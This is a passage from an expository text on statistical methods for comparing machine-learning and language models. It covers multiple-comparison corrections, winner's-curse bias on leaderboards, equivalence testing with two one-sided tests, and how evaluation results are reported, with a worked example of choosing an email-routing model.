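| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | 99.99% | 92% |

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 2,000 repetitions, the six uncorrected tests gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. The rate is lower because the pairs have models in common. The paper instead attributes the gap to the correlation of 0.5 that the simulation assumed between the models' scores, but any correlation that was the same for every pair of models would give the same result, because the part of the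 scores that all models share cancels out of every difference.

### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so with $m$ tests a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below $0.05/m$. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related. For confidence intervals, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.64 for 6 comparisons, 2.94 for 15 and 3.65 for 190. Every interval then contains its true difference in at least 95% of repeated test sets.

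Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose a company planned to compare A with four rivals:

| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0015 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant |
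| A and C | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | significant |
| A and D | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant, so stop |
| A and E | 0.040 | 0.05 | not tested |

The comparison with E has a p-value of 0.040, which is below 0.05, but it does not count as significant because the procedure stopped before reaching it. The Bonferroni correction would apply a threshold of 0.0125 to every comparison, and only the difference from B would be significant.

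The rising thresholds still keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose A is really no different from $m_0$ of its rivals. When the procedure reaches the first of those comparisons, all $m_0$ are still untested, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ p-values to fall below $0.05/m_0$, which happens at most 5% of the time.

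### What survives correction on real benchmarks

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly at the 5% level before correction, and 3 still did after either correction.

For one of those three, the 3.8-point lead of Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B, significance depends on the choice between defensible methods. The lead passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 when Mandujano Reyes used a separate paired test for each pair. A mixed-effects model, which estimates one standard error for all pairs, gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above that threshold. Even that result would have been significant under Holm's procedure, because two comparisons had already passed and the threshold had risen to 0.05/13 = 0.0038.

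The uncorrected count was 5 with or without pairing, but pairing matters after correction. The standard error of a difference is about 1.6 points unpaired, compared with 1.3 paired. With the unpaired standard error, only the largest gap, 5.3 points, would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models, each based on 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. But Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so he could not pair the models' answers by question. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would make the standard errors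 about 30% smaller, and all three gaps would be significant even after the correction.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they do not report. Chandrahas therefore corrects for 36 pairs but discusses only eight of them. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) likewise corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems, because a shortlist of pairs would depend on which systems had scored best.

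### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of many models also biases the winner's score upward. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers a separate set of 1,000 independent questions. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will on average be about 1.87 × 1.26 = 2.4 points too high.

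An ordinary 95% interval around the top score contains the true score of 80% only about 60% of the time. The interval misses if any of the 20 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each score has a 97.5% chance of not being that high, so the chance that none of them is that high is $0.975^{20}=0.60$.

If the models answer the same questions, the bias is smaller, because an easy set raises every score together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the expected bias is

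$$\kappa_K\times\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1-r},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average height of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws: 0.56 for 2 models, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found a related benefit among image classifiers, whose similarity to one another lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before overfitting to it.

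A fresh test set removes the bias, because the luck that made a model win on the first set of questions does not carry over to the second. So the winner's expected score on the new set is 80%, and the ordinary interval is valid again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises evaluators to keep a sealed test set for this purpose. If there are no fresh cases, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers an adjusted interval for the winner that allows for any dependence between the candidates.

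When the models really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for normally distributed scores. If true accuracies vary between models with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors in the scores are independent with standard error $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

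For 20 models with $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1.26 points, the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The winner is also truly better than the average model by 1.7 points on average, so choosing it is sensible, but its users should expect a lower accuracy than the leaderboard shows.

Even a single candidate can have an inflated score if developers keep only changes that appear to help. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy by one standard error. It will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured change will be too favourable by 1.5 standard errors on average.

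### The bias on public leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the winner's bias on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they drew a random sample of 268 tasks with replacement, ranked the entries again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 such samples and multiplied it by √(268/500), because the bias is larger in a smaller sample. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points.

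If all 173 entries had been equally good, with a correlation of 0.5, the bias would have been about 3.5 points. Most are too far behind to win by luck, so only the few close contenders add to the bias. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) also found that the bias is largest for near-ties and small samples. When one candidate is clearly ahead, correcting its score can make the estimate less accurate.

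To check their correction, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The leader's score on the first half averaged 2.4 points too high, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. They calculated that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers claim a new record only when their lead exceeds the estimated bias. This is a rough guide, because luck also inflated the previous leader's score, and the two biases partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

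The bias is harder to estimate when developers keep their lower-scoring entries secret. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

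The 95% intervals for those two scores extended about 21 points in each direction. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with the same precision, the highest-scoring one would, on average, score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them would have been real. Counting only the votes cast after the choice would remove the part due to luck.

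### One error bar per model

With two models, an analyst can size the error bars so that they just touch when the paired difference is at the threshold of significance. But readers of a leaderboard may want to compare any pair of models. Four models form six pairs, each with its own correlation, and the analyst has only four bar lengths to adjust, so in general no set of lengths is right for every pair.

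Suppose a leaderboard lists two versions of model A and two versions of model B. The paired standard error is 0.5 points between versions of the same model and 1.5 points between A and B. Bars extending 0.49 points each way work for comparing two versions of the same model, because the bars touch when the scores differ by 0.98 points (1.96 × 0.5), which is the threshold for a significant difference. For a version of A and a version of B, that threshold is 2.94 points (1.96 × 1.5), but their bars would still separate once the gap passed 0.98.

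Some leaderboards have measured every model against one fixed baseline. Wang shows that this fails in general, because two similar models may both be very different from the baseline. Both then have long error bars, even though the difference between them is known precisely.

Wang finds that approximate bars often work in practice, because with one answer per question the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. Bars that extend about one standard error in each direction will then touch when the difference between two models is roughly at the threshold of significance. Wang suggests that the two standard errors are so regularly close because developers train language models on similar data with similar methods.

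The approximation is less accurate near chance level on a multiple-choice test, where models' errors are closer to independent, so the bars would be too short. Averaging many answers to each question also makes it less accurate, because averaging removes much of the variation common to all pairs, and what remains depends more on the particular pair.

Even accurate error bars are meant for comparing one pair of models chosen in advance. With 20 equally good models, the error bars of the highest and lowest scorers would fail to overlap in 92% of test sets. Xu and colleagues instead show each model's range of plausible ranks. They rank the models again on many random draws of tasks to find this range. On SWE-bench Verified, both leaders have an 80% range of 1st to 6th place, and 13 entries belong to the leading group.

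### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

A researcher who compares two models on ten metrics and reports only the metric with the most favourable gap has made ten comparisons, even if the paper contains only one confidence interval. With a different test set, another metric might have looked best, and the researcher would have reported that one.

Medical regulators have long dealt with this problem, because a drug trial can measure many outcomes. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the chance that an ineffective drug will appear to help on at least one of several independent outcomes, when any one is enough for the trial to succeed. That chance is 2.5% with one outcome, about 5% with two, 7% with three and 22% with ten. Similarly, a developer who can choose among ten independent metrics, each tested the same way, has a 22% chance of finding one on which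 a new model appears better when it is not.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a comparison of methods for training language models in which the winner depended on the metric. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest reward within the full budget of 100 steps. Both metrics are legitimate, as in the earlier examples of true disagreement, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can support either method. The paper advises researchers to fix the metric and the training budget beforehand and to report every metric for every method.

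*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing one primary metric tied to the main claim and a few secondary metrics, and reporting all the secondary results whether or not they favour the new method. Readers can then judge how surprising the best secondary result is.

### When correction is too strict

Metrics are usually correlated, and the Bonferroni correction ignores this. Suppose the measured gaps on two metrics have a correlation of 0.9 when the models are equally good. The chance that at least one gap is significant at the 5% level is then about 7%, compared with 9.75% for independent metrics. Bonferroni still halves the threshold, as if the two false-alarm rates added up to 10%. For ten metrics that measure nearly the same thing, it sets a threshold of 0.005 when something close to 0.05 would do. A bootstrap that redraws whole test cases avoids this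 problem because it keeps the correlations and shows how large the largest gap tends to be by chance.

A strict threshold also causes researchers to miss real differences. With 190 comparisons, finding a given difference with 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many test cases as with one planned comparison.

Some comparisons need no correction. According to the FDA, a single primary outcome declared in advance needs none, because there is only one way to succeed. The same applies to comparing two models on one primary metric declared in advance, although with 20 models the researchers would still have to correct for the number of pairs. A claim that one model is better on both accuracy and log loss also needs no correction, because the model must pass both tests. Requiring both does reduce power. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance of passing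 both is 64%.

The FDA also exempts exploratory outcomes, which researchers do not use to support a conclusion. For a large exploratory search, such as a screen of hundreds of model variants, a researcher may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences called significant. This finds more of the real differences but allows a few false alarms, which is reasonable if the researcher will retest the promising variants on new cases.

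## Which differences matter, and how to report them

A difference can remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons and still be too small to matter. Two models almost never have exactly the same expected loss, so with enough cases nearly any comparison becomes significant. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of cases and one is truly more accurate by 0.1 percentage points, a test on about 390,000 cases has an 80% chance of giving a significant result.

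### A real difference that is not worth paying for

Suppose a company uses a model to send customer emails to the right department. It receives 2 million emails a year, and each misrouted email costs €1 to correct. A supplier offers model X, which would cost €10,000 a year more than the current model. X pays for itself only if it prevents at least 10,000 errors a year, which means an error rate at least 0.5 percentage points lower. Statisticians call such a threshold the smallest difference (or effect size) of interest.

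The company tests both models on 400,000 emails. The current model misroutes 8.2% and X misroutes 8.0%. The two disagree on 4% of the emails, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.04/400,000), or 0.032 percentage points. X's 0.2-point lead is more than six standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.26 points. But even a 0.26-point improvement would save only €5,200 a year, about half of what X costs, so the company should keep its current model.

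With a test set of only 500 emails, the company could not have decided. Suppose X is right on 11 emails that the current model gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the current model gets right. The measured lead is again 0.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 2.0, so X might save €40,000 a year or add €32,000 in errors. The difference is not significant, but that does not show that the models are equally good.

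The same mistake is easy to make with real comparisons. *PaperCritic* (2026) presents a model that judges whether scientific papers are sound, and compares it with five others on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model led Claude Opus 5 by 6.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.8) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.8 points (−0.8 to 12.6). Only the first lead is significant, but the two are almost the same size, and the second could be as large as 12 points. The paper states that the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, the lead over Claude Opus 5 (p ≈ 0.04) would not be significant either.

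Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Nearly all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

### Two one-sided tests

To show that two models are practically equal, a researcher has to rule out every difference large enough to matter. The usual method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug works like the original. The researcher chooses a margin $M$, normally the smallest difference of interest, and runs two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a true difference of $-M$ or lower, and the other a true difference of $M$ or higher. For a large test set, both succeed at the 5% level if

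$$\frac{\bar d+M}{\mathrm{SE}}>1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\bar d-M}{\mathrm{SE}}<-1.645.$$

This happens exactly when the 90% interval, $\bar d\pm1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, lies entirely between $-M$ and $M$.

A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate. If the true difference is $M$ or more, the upper end of the interval falls below the true difference in 5% of test sets, so we wrongly call the models equivalent at most 5% of the time. The same applies to the lower end if the true difference is $-M$ or less. The two error rates do not add together, because the true difference cannot be beyond both limits at once.

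Lakens distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the difference is significant and whether the models are equivalent. It helps to divide one of them further, because a significant difference that fails the equivalence test may or may not be large enough to matter. For the email company's margin of 0.5 points:

| Measured lead | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
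| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 to 0.25 | yes | better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.35 | no | practically equal |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.71 to 1.69 | yes | better by enough to matter |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.37 to 1.03 | yes | better, but perhaps by too little |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | −1.3 to 1.7 | no | undecided |

A company that wants to replace its model with a cheaper one needs only one of the two tests. It has to rule out that the cheaper model is worse by $M$ or more, but it doesn't have to rule out that the cheaper model is better.

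If the models are truly equal, showing equivalence with 80% power takes $8.6\,s_d^2/M^2$ cases, compared with $7.8\,s_d^2/M^2$ to detect a true difference of size $M$. For the email company, showing equivalence would take about 13,700 emails. If X is truly better by 0.2 points, the number rises to about 27,500, because the true difference is closer to the margin. Detecting that 0.2-point difference would take about 78,500. The company therefore needs far fewer emails to show that X is not worth its price than to show that X is better at all.

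Comparing training methods requires enough training runs as well as enough test cases. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) re-examine an experiment by Knopov that compared two methods with two runs each. The score was the AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, within the chosen margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33, so it did not show that the methods were equivalent within that margin.

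With so few runs, that outcome was almost certain. Knopov and Shvai put the chance of showing equivalence at about 3%. Their calculations imply a standard deviation between runs of roughly 0.008, which is also the standard error of the difference with two runs per method. The multiplier is then at least 2.92 instead of 1.645, so the 90% interval would typically extend 0.023 or more in each direction, over twice the margin. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would take 12 runs of each. When the number of runs is planned from a small pilot, they suggest using an upper confidence limit for the variance, because the pilot's own estimate often leads to too few runs.

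### Choosing the margin before the test

It is best to calculate the margin from costs, as the email company could. In medicine, researchers can ask patients whether they feel better. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 mm on a 100 mm scale as the smallest important difference in back pain, because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

Benchmark scores rarely have such an anchor. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether its eight top-scoring models were equivalent within 5 percentage points. It chose that margin because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. This reasoning supports treating the eight as one group, but it is less useful for choosing among them, because a user for whom every error has serious consequences may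 care about a 4-point difference, however far behind the other models are.

When researchers can't base the margin on theory or costs, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest difference they have the resources to study. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This is honest if the researchers state it, but smaller studies get wider margins. Lakens accepts that a test using such a margin cannot show that a difference is too small to matter to anyone.

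A researcher who sees the interval before choosing the margin can always choose one wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that would contain each comparison's 90% interval, but uses it only to show which effects the data exclude. For one estimate of −0.08 standard deviations, that margin is 0.43. The paper calls this result inconclusive, since few people would have accepted so wide a margin in advance.

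Minimum scores for a single model should also be set before the results are known. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing language models before high-stakes use, calls for evaluators to do this for each quality they measure, but nobody did so in its own trial. The system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed on two qualities if the minimum for each had been 0.80. The card records that no release followed.

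### What papers and developers report now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

Practice varies greatly between fields, and so does the kind of uncertainty that papers report:

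- **Graph machine learning**, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules. The share of papers that gave standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has not risen since, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026).
- **Methods for unbalanced data.** *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 studies of a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare class. Of these, 52 used a significance test, but only 24 gave standard deviations. Nineteen tested their method against each rival separately without correcting for the number of comparisons.
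- **Predicting software defects.** *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found significance tests in 46 of 101 studies. The most common number of repetitions was one.

In medical imaging, most papers claim more than their results support. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that more than 80% of the papers it examined claimed their new method outperformed earlier ones. It used the published scores and an estimate of how closely such models agree to calculate the probability that each claim was false. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and in 53% of the papers on outlining structures in them.

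The evidence on how AI developers report uncertainty in their own announcements is mostly examples. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that Google DeepMind gave accuracy plus or minus one standard error, while Scale AI's leaderboard labelled its error bars only as a "range". Anthropic said some of its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but not whether they showed a standard error or an interval. If the resampling was only within problems, the bars would also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. METR's report on how long a task AI models can complete was the only one Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals.

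Readers often cannot fill in the details a report leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5%, the paper's chosen threshold, about half the time.

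### Checklists, official guidance and software

Some conferences require authors to complete a checklist. The one reproduced in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes instructions to state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how the authors calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Whether checklists change behaviour is unclear. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) studied papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found no statistical evidence that documentation improved faster after checklists arrived (p = 0.84). This nonsignificant result does not show that checklists have no effect.

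Official guidance is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft practices for testing language models, and one of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. In a separate report, Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether an accuracy figure describes only the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. The choice can change the conclusion, because some pairs of the 22 models they studied differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

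*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators the joint advice of nine countries and the European Union. It tells them to define in advance what they are measuring, and recommends power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, including how a reader should decide whether a difference matters.

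Software already does much of the arithmetic. In 2024 Miller noted that the Inspect testing framework had a built-in function for the standard error of a score, and that OpenAI's evaluation software used the bootstrap. Those figures describe one model at a time. The evalci library by Chandrahas uses a single command to calculate the difference between two models from a table with one score per question and model, and reports the confidence interval, p-value and number of questions. It reads the output of two common testing programs and can account for clusters and multiple comparisons. The analyst still has to choose the metric and the margin, and record how many times each model was trained.

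### A model report

Suppose the email company now tests model Y, which costs the same as X, on 20,000 emails. Y correctly routes 620 emails that the current model gets wrong, and the current model correctly routes 400 that Y gets wrong, so Y makes 220 fewer errors. Several emails may come from one customer, so the company clusters the standard error by customer, which raises it from 0.16 to 0.18 points. The last column of the report shows what each line requires.

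| Line | Entry | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 20,000 emails from 8,000 customers, all from September 2026 | saved scores |
| Primary metric | Error rate, because each misrouted email costs €1 | a decision before the test |
| Smallest difference of interest | 0.5 points, where Y's savings equal its extra cost | a decision before the test |
| Average loss (standard error) | Current model 8.2% (0.21), Y 7.1% (0.20) | saved scores |
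| Paired difference | Y better by 1.1 points, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.45 | saved scores |
| What the interval covers | A new draw of customers from the same month; not other months or retrained models | a written statement |
| Other metrics | Log loss: current model better by 0.019, 95% interval 0.008 to 0.030 | saved probabilities |
| Fewest cases that reverse the result | 221 emails (1.1%); dropping 121 (0.6%) brings the lead below 0.5 points | saved scores |
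| Training runs | One of each model | new runs, if more than one |
| Comparisons made | Two candidates, X and Y, each against the current model | a record of all tests |

The whole interval for the paired difference is above 0.5 points, so Y seems worth its price. But when the company reads the 620 emails that only Y got right, it finds that 160 concern a product recall in September, compared with 10 of the 400 that only the current model got right. Without the 600 emails about the recall, Y's lead falls to 0.36 points (70 fewer errors in 19,400 emails), with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.69.

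A conclusion that stays within these results might read:

> On customer emails from September 2026, model Y misrouted 1.1 fewer emails per hundred than the current model (95% interval 0.75 to 1.45), more than the 0.5 needed to cover its cost. About two thirds of this lead came from emails about one product recall. Without them the lead was 0.36 (0.03 to 0.69), so Y may not cover its cost in an ordinary month. Y had the worse log loss, so its stated probabilities should be corrected before staff use them to choose which emails to check. These results apply to one trained copy of each model.

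The usual summary, "Y significantly outperforms the current model (p < 0.001)", is true of the error rate on these emails. If the company read only that, it would probably buy Y, while the full report gives it a reason to test a second month first.

### Is such a report too long or too expensive?

Only the comparisons that support a paper's main claims need a full report, which can go in an appendix with the conclusion in the main text. Most papers compare many models on many benchmarks, and ten lines for each pair would be unreadable. For the other comparisons, Miller suggests a compact format, with the number of questions and clusters beside each benchmark and the standard error in brackets under each score.

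Reporting these things also takes less work than it seems. Half of the lines in the table come from scores and probabilities that the company already has, and a laptop can calculate them in seconds. Choosing the metric and the margin takes some thought but no computing. Developers who keep their questions secret, so that models cannot train on them, can still publish the score on each numbered question. Others could then calculate the paired difference and the fewest cases that reverse it, although they could not see what those cases have in common.

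Cost is often a fair reason not to repeat training runs of large language models. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* gives this reason for answering "No" to the checklist's question about error bars. It reports one run per setting and checks whether the same trends appear at several model sizes and in several training set-ups. This is useful evidence about the trends, but it does not give a standard error for any single comparison. Even when more runs are too expensive, a paper can easily state that there was only one.
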